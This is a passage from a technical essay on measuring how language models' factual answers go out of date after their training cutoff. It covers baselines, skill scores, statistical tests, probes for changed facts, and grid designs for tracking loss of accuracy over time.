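To compare the two for right-or-wrong questions, let $S(t)$ be the survival probability of the old answer and $q$ the share of the time that the most common answer is right. Persistence is better as long as $S(t)$ exceeds $q$. With a half-life of $h$, and ignoring answers that change back, it stays better until

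$$t = h \log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

Suppose coaches' time in the job has a half-life of one year, and naming a club's most frequent past coach is right 10% of the time. Persistence is then the better baseline for the first 3.3 years after the cutoff. That is longer than the 28 months between Claude Opus 3's cutoff and its retirement, so the examiner can nearly always use persistence for questions like this.

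A forecast can combine the two baselines if it gives probabilities instead of a single name. For example, it might give the old coach a 35% chance of still having the job after 18 months and divide the remaining 65% among other candidates.

Growing quantities don't have a stable average, so climatology for them is the last known value plus the usual growth since then. Take a price index that stood at 300 at the cutoff, normally rises 2.5% a year, and has reached 315 after 18 months. Persistence gives 300, which is 15 points too low, while the usual growth gives 311.3, which is 3.7 points too low. A model that answers 308 misses by 7 points. Its skill is 0.53 against persistence but −0.89 against the trend, so the answer shows only that the model has picked up the tendency of prices to rise. Mason warns that trends can make worthless forecasts look skilful, and suggests scoring the trend separately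 from the variation around it.

A third useful reference is an up-to-date source, such as an official website on the day of the question, which shows what the user could have found by looking the answer up. Suppose such a source would get 96% of the worked example's questions right (an invented figure), 30 points more than the model's 66%. The list of answers from the cutoff would get 77.7%, which splits this gap into two parts. The list is 18.3 points below the up-to-date source because the world has changed, and the model is another 11.7 points below the list for reasons unrelated to changes after the cutoff.

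### The worked example's skill score

Putting the worked example's numbers into the formula gives

$$\frac{66 - 77.7}{100 - 77.7} = -0.52$$

The negative sign means that the model did worse than a frozen snapshot of the correct answers at its cutoff date. This can happen because older text may outnumber newer text in the training data. A model may then give an answer that was already out of date at its cutoff, as Llama 2 did for Paris Saint-Germain's coach. When Elbadry and colleagues asked the same model who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, it answered Toshiba, though the owner that year was Sharp. The snapshot would contain none of these errors, and it would have no gaps, invented names or refusals, all of which lower a model's score.

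A model could reach 66% simply by having learned 85% of the list and repeating it. The three groups of questions would then come out roughly as follows:

| Facts | List right | Model right | Model's accuracy | Model's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with a 20-year half-life | 475 | 403 | 80.6% | −2.88 |
| 300 with a 4-year half-life | 231 | 197 | 65.7% | −0.49 |
| 200 with a 1-year half-life | 71 | 60 | 30.0% | −0.09 |
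| All 1,000 | 777 | 660 | 66.0% | −0.52 |

A year and a half after the cutoff, the model falls furthest short of the list on the slow-changing facts, by 72 answers out of 500, even though its 81% accuracy would look good to an examiner who tested only those facts. Its accuracy on the fast-changing facts looks very poor, but there it is only 11 answers behind the list.

The skill score of −2.88 also needs some caution, because the formula divides by the number of slow facts expected to change, which is only 25. If 20 had changed and the model still got 403 right, its skill would be −3.85, and with 30 changes it would be −2.23. For facts that rarely change, the difference in correct answers is easier to interpret than the skill score.

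Skill can rise even as the answers get worse. Suppose a round of elections lowers the list's accuracy from 77.7% to 70%. If a model still repeats 85% of the list, its accuracy drops from 66% to 59.5%, but its skill rises from −0.52 to −0.35. Mittermaier describes this drawback, which is another reason to publish the accuracy of both the model and the baseline.

### Questions that are too easy

Persistence can also make a model's score overstate its knowledge. Qian and colleagues found that repeating the previous month's value correctly answers 47% of FinDendro's numerical questions. Suppose a model has learned 30% of the values and repeats the previous month's value for the rest. It would score about 63% (30% plus 47% of the remaining 70%), more than twice the share it has learned. If it were scored only on the questions that repetition gets wrong, it would get 30%.

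*FinCutBench* (2026), which tests financial knowledge month by month, tries to avoid the problem by choosing facts that are hard to infer from earlier information. One example is a central bank's interest-rate decision. This is a weak choice, at least for the Federal Reserve, because guessing that the rate is unchanged is so often correct.

Leaving out the easy questions makes sense when the aim is to find out what a model knows or where its knowledge ends. But it would make a comparison with persistence meaningless, because persistence would score zero on the remaining questions. An examiner who wants both results should ask all the questions and analyse the answers twice, once with the easy ones and once without.

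Mixing easy and hard groups can also make forecasts appear skilful when they aren't, as Hamill and Juras (2006) show for places or seasons with different climates. The same can happen when the task is to say whether each of 200 facts has changed. Suppose 5 facts have changed in a slow group of 100, and 65 have changed in a fast group of 100. Always answering "unchanged" is right 65% of the time. Someone who says "unchanged" for every slow fact and "changed" for every fast one is right 80% of the time, which gives a skill of 0.43 relative to that baseline. But this person has only given the most common answer within each group, so the skill there is zero. The safest approach is to compare each group with its own baseline before combining the results.

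### Could the gap be chance?

The model and the list answer the same questions, so the examiner should compare them question by question. Only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is better.

Real models are messier than one that repeats 85% of the list. They sometimes get a changed fact right, perhaps because the change was announced before the cutoff or because of a lucky guess. Suppose that in the worked example the list alone is right on 159 questions and the model alone on 42. The totals are still 777 and 660. If neither were better, these 201 questions should split about evenly. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, divides the difference by the square root of the sum:

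$$z = \frac{159 - 42}{\sqrt{159 + 42}} = 8.3$$

A test statistic beyond about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, so 8.3 leaves little doubt that the two scores differ. The standard error of the 11.7-point gap is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% range of 9.0 to 14.4 points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would raise the standard error to 2.0 points. The skill score has a range of about −0.68 to −0.37, which is wider relative to the score because the number of facts that changed also depends partly on chance.

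When answers are probabilities, the size of each error matters as well as which forecaster did better on each question. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares several models on questions about recent events. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on 51% of the questions, but its average error was significantly larger (a Brier score of 0.141 against 0.120, where lower is better). OpenAI's o3 scored 0.124, which was not significantly different from Claude's score (p = 0.16). Even a significant difference would not have shown which model was the better forecaster, because *AIA Forecaster* attributes Claude's lead to foreknowledge of the events.

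These tests assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence, but one event can change many answers. A new president brings in new ministers and agency heads, and a merger can change the owner of a dozen brands at once. A model that did not learn about the merger will probably get all of those owners wrong. Errors can also cluster when nothing has changed. A model that learned little about a small country's football league may get all of its coaches wrong.

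Clustered standard errors allow for this. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only the model is right on question $i$, −1 if only the list is right, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ questions and an average of $\bar d$, the examiner sorts the questions into groups $g$ that share an event, and adds up the deviations within each group before squaring:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

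Suppose a merger took place before the cutoff but the model never learned of it, so the model gets ten questions about it wrong, while the list gets all ten right. These questions add 7.8 to the sum under the square root if they are treated as separate, and 78 if they are treated as one group.

If all 1,000 questions came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group, they would carry about as much information as 182 independent questions. The standard error would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 points, and the 95% range for the gap would widen, running from 5.4 to 18.0 points. The model would still be clearly worse than the list, but a true gap of 4 or 5 points could easily go undetected.

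The examiner should define the groups before seeing the results and make them broad when in doubt, for example by putting all the posts that one government fills into the same group. With only a handful of events, even clustered errors are unreliable. The forecasting test by Arunkumar and colleagues had 150 forecasts but covered only 50 quarters of growth. They recommend reporting the smallest difference a test could have detected, along with the results when each period is left out. An examiner of facts can report the same things, leaving out large events instead of periods. If most of the gap disappears when one election is left out, the test has mainly measured what the model knew about that election.

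## Separating outdated answers from other errors

Eighteen months after its cutoff, the model in the worked example gets 34% of its answers wrong. Some of those answers went out of date after training, but others would have been wrong even at the cutoff. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that models asked about matters beyond their training period often make something up or give an answer that used to be right. A count of right and wrong answers can't separate these errors, which need different remedies.

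In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) asked 24 models about 130 facts concerning large countries, star athletes and major organizations, and compared the answers with Wikidata's dated entries. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the current entry, outdated if it matched an earlier one, and irrelevant if it matched none. In December 2023, GPT-4's answers were 80% correct, 13% outdated and 7% irrelevant, while Llama 2 Chat's were 51%, 37% and 12%. This method ignores the model's cutoff, so an answer naming a coach who left last month is counted as outdated, just like one naming a coach who left ten years ago.

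### Five kinds of answer

Elbadry and colleagues bring in the cutoff. Their examples all come from Llama 2, with its September 2022 cutoff:

| Kind of answer | Name in the paper | Question | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fact unchanged | Stable-correct | Who chaired the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
| Older than it should be, fact unchanged | Anachronism | Who owned Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
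| Older than it should be, fact changed | Stale-recall | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Right at the cutoff, outdated since | Obsolete-current | Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Invented | Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

"Changed" means that the person or company that is the right answer took over after the model's cutoff.

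Under the rules in the paper's appendix, a "stale-recall" answer names someone who left the role before the cutoff, as Tuchel did by 21 months. The main text describes these answers as naming someone who was correct during training, which could be misread as the holder at the cutoff. Answers that name the holder at the cutoff belong in "obsolete-current", which is the category to count for failed persistence forecasts.

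In this experiment, few of the errors were of that kind. These are the wrong answers about changed facts:

| Model | Right at the cutoff | Already old at the cutoff | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 165 | 190 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 58 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 76 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 | 18 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56 | 71 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29 | 41 | 187 |

Only 7% to 21% of each model's errors on changed facts named the holder at the cutoff, and at least half were invented answers. These are small models, and many of the questions are about obscure subjects, such as NK Lokomotiva, a football club in Zagreb. On the prominent facts in *DyKnow*, about three quarters of Llama 2 Chat's wrong answers had once been right. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and kept the best result. Still,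 models' errors are probably mostly outdated answers on well-known subjects and mostly invented answers on obscure ones.

The five kinds also leave out the largest group, wrong answers about unchanged facts that don't name an earlier holder. These make up 46% to 76% of each model's answers, and Elbadry and colleagues use them only for training. The group includes both made-up answers and answers that are too new, such as naming Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor in 2012, three years before he took office.

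### Matching an answer to a dated list

The sorting is automatic. The program works through these steps:

1. Set aside output that is mostly symbols or formatting.
2. Normalize the answer and the names on the list, by putting everything in lower case, turning punctuation into spaces and separating accents from letters.
3. Look for a holder whose full name matches. If there is none, try the distinctive words without titles such as "president", then the surname, then a single word, then a place name. Treat an ambiguous match as no match.
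4. If the matched holder is the right answer for the year in question, mark the answer correct.
5. Otherwise, compare the holder's term with the effective cutoff. If the term ended before the cutoff, the answer was already old. If the holder was in office at the cutoff, the answer has gone out of date since.
6. If nobody matches, record a refusal if the answer contains a refusal phrase, and an invention if it doesn't.

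The program finds that Tom Wolf was governor from January 2015 to January 2023. The model's cutoff was September 2022, so the answer "Governor Tom Wolf" was right at the time.

Most matching errors inflate the count of invented answers. The brothers Nawaz and Shehbaz Sharif have both been prime minister of Pakistan, so the answer "Sharif" is ambiguous and counts as invented. If the list gives WhatsApp's owner only as Meta, the answer "Facebook" also counts as invented, though only the company's name has changed. Loose matching causes the opposite error when an invented person shares a surname with a former holder of the post, because the answer then counts as outdated. The examiner should read a sample of the unmatched answers to see how often answers are wrongly counted as invented.

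An outdated answer can look correct when a former office-holder returns. If Llama 2 named Donald Trump as US president in 2026, the program would mark the answer correct even if the model was recalling his first term. The list can also be too simple. Toshiba still owned about a fifth of Dynabook until mid-2020, so Llama 2's answer for that year was less wrong than it looks. Bilić once managed Lokomotiv Moscow, which suggests the model confused two clubs.

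String matching is of little use when answers aren't names. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the current answer and the earlier ones, and had it grade each response as current, outdated or incorrect. They reported that the grader was about 96% accurate.

A wrong cutoff date puts some answers in the wrong group even when every name matches. Elbadry and colleagues use December 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the model's score on the dated news questions fell in March 2023. Suppose a coach left in June 2023 and the model still names him. The answer is an anachronism under the December cutoff, because the model should have known about his successor, but it is outdated under the March cutoff, because he was still the coach when the model's knowledge ended.

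Pęzik and colleagues found that models often have several partial cutoffs, so sorting answers by any single date will misplace some of them. One precaution is to repeat the sorting with the earliest and latest plausible dates. In the worked example, the cutoff was between 15 and 21 months before the test, so facts that changed would explain between 19.6 and 24.8 of the 34 points of error.

### Splitting the 34 points

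At the central estimate of 18 months, 22.3 of the 34 points come from changed facts and 11.7 from unchanged ones, assuming the model gets every changed fact wrong. In the messier version of the example, the model was right on 42 changed facts and wrong on 159 unchanged ones, so the split is 18.1 and 15.9. The examiner should therefore count errors question by question instead of subtracting one total from another.

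An evaluator can divide the 11.7 points further by asking every question again with the cutoff date in it, as in "Who was the head coach in June 2025?" Suppose the model then gets 90% of the cutoff answers right, with the same accuracy for every kind of fact. It apparently never learned the other 10%, which includes 78 of the 777 unchanged facts and accounts for 7.8 points. The remaining 3.9 points come from facts that the model knows but answers with an older value when the question has no date.

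The same percentages apply to the changed facts, which gives this breakdown of all 340 errors:

| | Changed since the cutoff | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was right at the cutoff | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Answer was already old at the cutoff | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Model never learned the fact | 22 | 78 | 100 |
| Total | 223 | 117 | 340 |

This split between ignorance and outdated answers depends on the assumption that the model knows slow-changing and fast-changing facts equally well. If it knew 95% of the slow-changing facts, 90% of the middle group and 77.5% of the fast-changing ones, its overall score on the dated questions would still be 90%. But most unchanged facts are slow-changing ones, which the model knows best, so ignorance would account for only 6.3 points and outdated answers for 5.4.

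Only newer information can fix the 22.3 points from changed facts, whether it comes from a search, a newer model or an edit to the weights. Mousavi and colleagues tried four editing methods on outdated facts, and the results depended heavily on the model. On a score combining success on the original and reworded questions, MEMIT, which rewrites many facts at once, reached 83% on GPT-J and 77% on Llama 2 Chat, but 33% on GPT-2. Mistral Instruct no longer produced meaningful text after being edited with MEMIT. Editing also requires someone to know which facts have changed.

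A later cutoff would not necessarily reduce the 7.8 points of ignorance. The model needs training text that covers these subjects better, or a source to consult. Even a reference book from the time of the cutoff would work, since these facts haven't changed.

The 3.9 points from old values are the easiest to recover, because the newer value is already in the weights. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, found that Llama 2's answers best matched the facts of 2019, three years before its cutoff. They trained it further on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, choosing the questions it already came closest to answering correctly. None of the questions mentioned a date. On new questions from different Wikipedia pages, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. The model can't have learned those answers from the extra training, so it was probably making better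 use of facts already in its weights. Adding "as of" and a year to the question, along with five examples, also helped, but less.

Nakshatri and colleagues tested 12 models on changes to cloud-computing services and on reports of disease outbreaks. They excluded documents from after each model's cutoff from its answer key, so every outdated answer they counted was already outdated at the cutoff. Outdated answers made up 23% to 54% of the answers to open questions. When the models saw a list of options for the questions they had answered with outdated information, they picked the current answer 32% to 45% of the time, depending on the subject. Guessing among four options would succeed 25% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the models had hidden knowledge of the current answer. Putting the current date in the prompt generally did not help. This fits the results for Vietnam's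 provinces, where a date in the question worked better than today's date in the system prompt.

### A probe for changed facts

Sorting answers this way requires an up-to-date list. Elbadry and colleagues also tried to detect changed facts from inside the model, without looking anything up. They asked the six models in the table above 3,511 questions about years from 2010 to 2026.

Their tool is a linear probe. While a model produces text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

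$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into that range. The probe reads $\mathbf{h}$ at the start of the model's answer. Elbadry's team fitted a separate probe for each model, using labels marking whether each fact had changed since that model's cutoff. They trained each probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest.

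The results are given as AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC used earlier. Here it is the share of pairs, each with one changed and one unchanged fact, in which the changed fact scores higher. Suppose three changed facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unchanged facts score 0.5 and 0.2. The changed fact scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

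The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Methods based on the model's confidence, or on probes trained to detect errors or uncertainty, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 across the six models.

Confidence still helps distinguish outdated answers from correct ones. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many next words, averaged 1.99 for stale-recall answers and 1.12 for correct ones. Only 31% of the stale-recall answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ. Confidence probably fails in the main comparison because these models also got many unchanged facts wrong. A method that detects doubtful answers will flag both kinds of error.

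A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With an AUROC of about 0.9, it might catch 80% of changed facts while flagging 15% of unchanged ones. In the worked example, that means 178 correct alarms and 117 false ones. Among the 500 slow-changing facts, it means 20 correct alarms and 71 false ones, so a system that looks a fact up whenever the probe fires would mostly look up facts that had not changed.

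Part of the probe's success could come from the year in the question. A change after a 2022 cutoff can't affect the right answer for 2014, so a probe could do well just by giving later years higher scores. When Elbadry and colleagues used all years, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. Restricting training and testing to years at least one year after the cutoff lowered it by 0.07 on average, to the 0.83 to 0.95 given above. The year probably still helps the probe somewhat, because a fact is more likely to have changed by 2026 than by 2024, although Elbadry and colleagues consider the problem solved.

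The study's strongest evidence comes from comparing pairs of models on facts that changed between their cutoffs. For example, Pennsylvania's change of governor in January 2023 falls between the cutoffs of Llama 2 and Mistral. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, and each was scored with its own probe. Across twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time.

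### What the probe could be reading

The probe can't detect that a fact changed after the model's training cutoff unless later text has leaked into the training data. Wolf left office in January 2023, but if an emergency law had kept him there, the same training on text up to September 2022 would have produced the same weights, and the probe would have given the same score. At best, the probe can pick up signs available by the cutoff that a change was likely. In Pennsylvania's case these signs were strong, since Wolf could not run for a third term in a row and the election was due that November.

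One candidate is expected turnover. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, trained linear probes to separate kinds of fact that can change, such as a player's team, from kinds that can't, such as a birthplace. On kinds of fact that the probes had not seen, they were right about 74% to 89% of the time, against 60% to 64% for a classifier that saw only the wording of the question. So models do represent whether a fact is changeable, and may well represent how quickly it changes. (Asking a model to predict how long a fact will last is a more direct test, covered under confidence.)

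The kind of fact alone helps considerably in identifying outdated answers. In the worked example, a rule that scores each fact high, medium or low according to how fast its kind changes has an AUROC of 0.82. The rule uses no information about the particular fact, yet it almost matches the weakest of the six probes. Elbadry and colleagues pool heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners in their main results, although these positions change hands at very different rates. A fairer test would score the probe separately on each kind of position.

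Llama 2's higher probe score in the comparison could also be explained by how recent the stored fact is. Llama 2's training data described a governor near the end of his time in office, while Mistral's could have described one who had just started. A probe that responds to time in office would score Llama 2 higher.

The comparison between models rules out explanations based on the prompt alone, such as how famous the state is or how the question is worded, but it rules out neither candidate above. It also doesn't fully rule out the calendar year, because each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff and may have learned which years fall after it. The largest comparison used 985 prompts, but holding back a fifth of the facts would leave only about 700 for testing. Unless the probes were retrained for this comparison, many of the prompts must have been about facts in the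 probes' training data, where the labels already differed between the two models.

There is also little evidence that the models use the information the probe detects. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that a linear probe shows whether information is present, not whether the model relies on it. When Elbadry and colleagues removed a closely related signal from Llama 2's internal state, none of 300 answers changed. In three other models, between 4% and 9% did. Strengthening the signal made the model's original answer less likely, whether that answer was correct or outdated. The researchers conclude that the signal reflects competition between possible holders rather than outdatedness, a more modest and more plausible claim than their paper's headline.

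A sharper test would compare posts that changed hands on schedule with posts whose holder died or resigned unexpectedly, matched by type and by time in office at the cutoff. A probe that picks up expected turnover should do well on the scheduled changes and no better than chance on the sudden ones. If it also detected the sudden ones, the most likely explanations would be that the model's cutoff is later than the examiner assumed or that the test is flawed.

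## Measuring the loss as time passes

The worked example gives one model's score at one lead time, but measuring how fast a model's answers go out of date requires scores at several. The basic design is a grid, with a row for each model's cutoff and a column for each date the questions refer to.

Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, built such a grid from tweets. They trained a language model on tweets up to the end of 2019, then trained it further every three months on 4.2 million newer ones and saved a copy each time. They tested every copy on 300,000 other tweets from each quarter of 2020 and 2021. Their measure is a variant of perplexity, so lower is better. Here are three of the eight quarterly models:

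| Training data up to | Tweets from early 2020 | Tweets from late 2020 | Tweets from late 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 4.52 | 4.69 | 5.14 |
| December 2020 | 4.53 | 4.36 | 4.86 |
| December 2021 | 4.47 | 4.26 | 4.46 |

Each row shows one model's results on increasingly recent tweets, and each column shows different models' results on the same tweets. The March 2020 model's perplexity rises by 13.7% across its row, and Loureiro and colleagues report that the usual loss is almost 10% a year.

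You can't tell from one row alone whether the model is out of date or the later tweets are harder to predict. But the December 2021 model, in the bottom row, saw tweets from the whole period, and its perplexity is almost the same on the earliest and latest test sets, so the late 2021 tweets were probably not much harder. The perplexity gap between the top and bottom models grows from 1.2% to 15.2%.

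Part of that gap comes from the amount of training, because the newest model was trained on about 124 million tweets and the oldest on 94 million. Loureiro and colleagues measured this effect for one quarter by training an extra model on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021, which gave it the same total as the December model. On tweets from late 2021, the extra old tweets lowered perplexity from 4.565 to 4.534, while the same number of new tweets lowered it to 4.463. Newer text therefore accounts for about 70% of the larger improvement.

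### Why one later test set is not enough

Many studies fill in only one column of the grid, training models on data from different years and testing them all on the latest year. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) point out in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* that this design can show the benefit of retraining but not that an old model has got worse. A model trained on 2014 data might score the same on every test year while newer models score higher.

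Their own grid shows how misleading a single test year can be. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to label the people, places and organizations in tweets, using one year of labelled tweets at a time. The scores are F1:

| Labelled tweets from | 2015 test | 2016 test | 2017 test | 2018 test | 2019 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| 2015 | | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
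| 2016 | | | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| 2017 | | | | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| 2018 | | | | | 80.0 |

The model trained on 2014 tweets scored ten points higher on tweets from five years later than on tweets from one year later. Every model tested on both 2018 and 2019 tweets scored about ten points higher on the 2019 ones, so those were probably easier to label. On average, a model scored 3.2 points higher in later years than in its first test year, but 0.5 points lower when 2019 is excluded. The average benefit of newer training data changes less, from 1.4 points with 2019 to 1.6 without it.

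Agarwal and Nenkova chose tasks whose right answers don't depend on the date, so we can learn little about facts from these results. RoBERTa still got worse at one task, sorting newspaper articles by section, and lost 3.7 points on average. Agarwal and Nenkova recommend testing every combination of training and test period.

### What a full grid still can't separate

Lead time is the question's date minus the model's cutoff, so any two of these determine the third. Epidemiologists have the same problem with age, calendar year and year of birth, as *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021) explains.

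Suppose a model's score depends on its generation (newer models tend to be better), on the date of the questions and on the lead time. With a cutoff $c$ and a question date $q$, the simplest version is

$$\text{score} = \alpha c + \beta q + \gamma (q - c)$$

plus a constant. Adding any number to both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and subtracting it from $\beta$ leaves every score unchanged. Here is an invented grid:

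| Cutoff | Questions from end of 2024 | Questions from end of 2025 | Questions from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| End of 2023 | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| End of 2024 | 80% | 72% | 64% |

Two explanations fit all nine scores exactly. Models may lose 8 points for every year of lead time, or they may lose nothing, with each generation 8 points better than the one before and each year's questions 8 points harder. Any mixture of the two also fits exactly, and adding more models or more years would not show which is correct.

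Only straight-line trends have this problem. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) notes that the non-linear parts of the three effects are easy to separate. A sharp drop at each model's own cutoff is non-linear, so an examiner can find the effective cutoff from a plot of scores. But attributing a steady decline after the cutoff to lead time requires an assumption.

Questions seem to vary in difficulty over time. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test of human-written puzzles, models scored lower on the 56 newest puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also scored lower on them, although their stated cutoffs are later than those puzzles. Their cutoffs can't explain these drops, so the newest puzzles may be harder. But with only 56 puzzles, the standard error of each drop is about 8 points, and some of the drops could be due to chance.

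### A control model

One way to measure the loss is to build two models that differ only in the dates of their training text. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues did this with news articles and scientific abstracts in *Mind the Gap* (2021). They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on 24,000 other documents from those two years, 1,000 for each month.

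Some months had longer documents, which raised perplexity, so a single model's perplexity would have been a poor guide. The difference between the two models is unaffected because both were tested on the same documents. The older model's perplexity was higher than the control's by 6% on one news collection, 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a second news collection, and all three gaps widened month by month. The gaps are hard to compare with each other because text from the test period made up 35% of the control's training data for the second news collection but only 6% for the first.

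Names and numbers went out of date fastest, and politics and sport did so faster than lifestyle topics. A model 60% larger had lower perplexity throughout, but its disadvantage grew at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller control model had overtaken it.

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained models on news ending in each year from 2012 to 2019 and asked them 438 questions about who held government posts in 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training data ended earlier. When they supplied an article containing the answer, a model trained to the end of 2008 did just as well on questions from 2009 as one trained to the end of 2009.

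Few examiners can train their own control model, so most must choose an existing model with a later cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show how much that choice matters. They gave five leading models forecasting questions settled after the models' cutoffs. Relative to the average human forecast, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. A common test for look-ahead leakage would have flagged these four models, although none could have seen the answers.

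Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate skill, leakage and recency, their term for a model's legitimate advantage on questions close to its cutoff. They use a control model to estimate recency and subtract it. They chose GPT-5 as the control for Qwen3.5-35B because the two models' scores responded to question dates in a similar way, and they found no significant leakage. Using the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control raised the leakage estimate to 0.055 Brier points, because a weak model benefits little from recent knowledge and the subtraction then removes too little recency.

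When measuring decay, too, a control doesn't have to be as good as the model under test, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But changes in question difficulty have to affect both in the same way.

### Matched questions and fixed panels

Another approach is to compare facts that changed with similar facts that did not. *LibEvoBench* (2026) does this with code libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that programmers use in their own programs. Scores on functions that changed between releases fell by 4.8 points across releases from before the models' cutoffs and by another 8.3 points across later releases. Scores on functions that did not change stayed flat, so newer releases don't seem to be harder in general. Elbadry and colleagues instead gave the same questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs.

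Matched questions should also have the same format. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step problems based on mathematics and physics papers from before and after the cutoffs of eight models. The eight models scored 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs.

The team then blanked out words in the papers' abstracts and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on abstracts from after the cutoff. On abstracts from an earlier collection of papers, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points.

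The two formats probably test different things, since having read the abstract helps a model fill in a blank, but a model can solve a self-contained problem without having seen the paper. Neither result gives a general rate at which knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rise on newer papers could come from a growing number of trivial papers, which make for easier problems.

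For facts about the world, the simplest solution is a fixed panel of questions, where only the right answers change. A frozen model without search gives much the same answers to undated questions at any time, so the examiner can collect its answers once and mark them against the right answers for each later month. Because the model and the questions stay the same, any fall in the score must come from changes in the facts. This works only if the service doesn't add today's date to the prompt.

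A panel chosen at the cutoff contains no companies, laws or government posts created since then. Users will ask about those too, so a fixed panel understates how much the model is missing.

### Separate models for every year

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) give every column of the grid its own control. They trained small models with 411 million weights, each on web text from a single year between 2013 and 2025, and did this for three separate text collections. All the models had the same design and amount of training.

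Let $L(s,t)$ be the loss of the model trained on year $s$ when it predicts text from year $t$. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.) The excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Subtracting $L(t,t)$, the loss of the model trained on the test year, from another model's loss on that year's text gives the excess loss, which corrects for how hard the text is to predict. In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between training year and test year. It was also larger when models were trained on older text and tested on newer text than the other way round.

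Thomas and colleagues consider this difference natural, because time runs in one direction. But it could also arise if newer web text were simply better training material. Let $g(s)$ be the loss that comes from the quality of year $s$'s text, and $f$ the loss that comes from the distance between the years. A model trained on 2015 and tested on 2020 then has an excess loss of

$$f(5) + g(2015) - g(2020)$$

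and a model trained on 2020 and tested on 2015 has

$$f(5) + g(2020) - g(2015)$$

If the 2020 text is better, $g(2020)$ is smaller, and predicting the future looks harder even though distance in time matters equally in both directions. This is again the problem of separating model generation from lead time. The quality scores used to filter the text stayed nearly constant in two of the collections, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, the crawl behind all three collections expanded considerably in 2017.

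Averaging the two directions cancels $g$ and leaves only $f(5)$. The finding that distance matters is therefore more secure than the finding about direction.

### Predicting a model's next score

In the larger part of the study, Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, including patents, court cases, medical papers and software flaws. Six of the 19 are versions of the others with reasoning switched on. They tested how well a model's past scores predict its score on the next year's or month's tasks. Many published test results average over items of all ages, which amounts to predicting that the next score will equal the historical mean.

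| Prediction | Average error, next year | Average error, next month |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Latest score | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Exponential smoothing averages scores, giving recent ones more weight, and Chronos-2 is a general-purpose forecasting model. A persistence forecast, which uses the latest score as the prediction, reduced the error by 35% for yearly scores and 20% for monthly ones. Methods that combine several months did even better, probably because a single month's score is noisier than a year's. The older the score, the less accurate the prediction, whether a model's scores were rising or falling.

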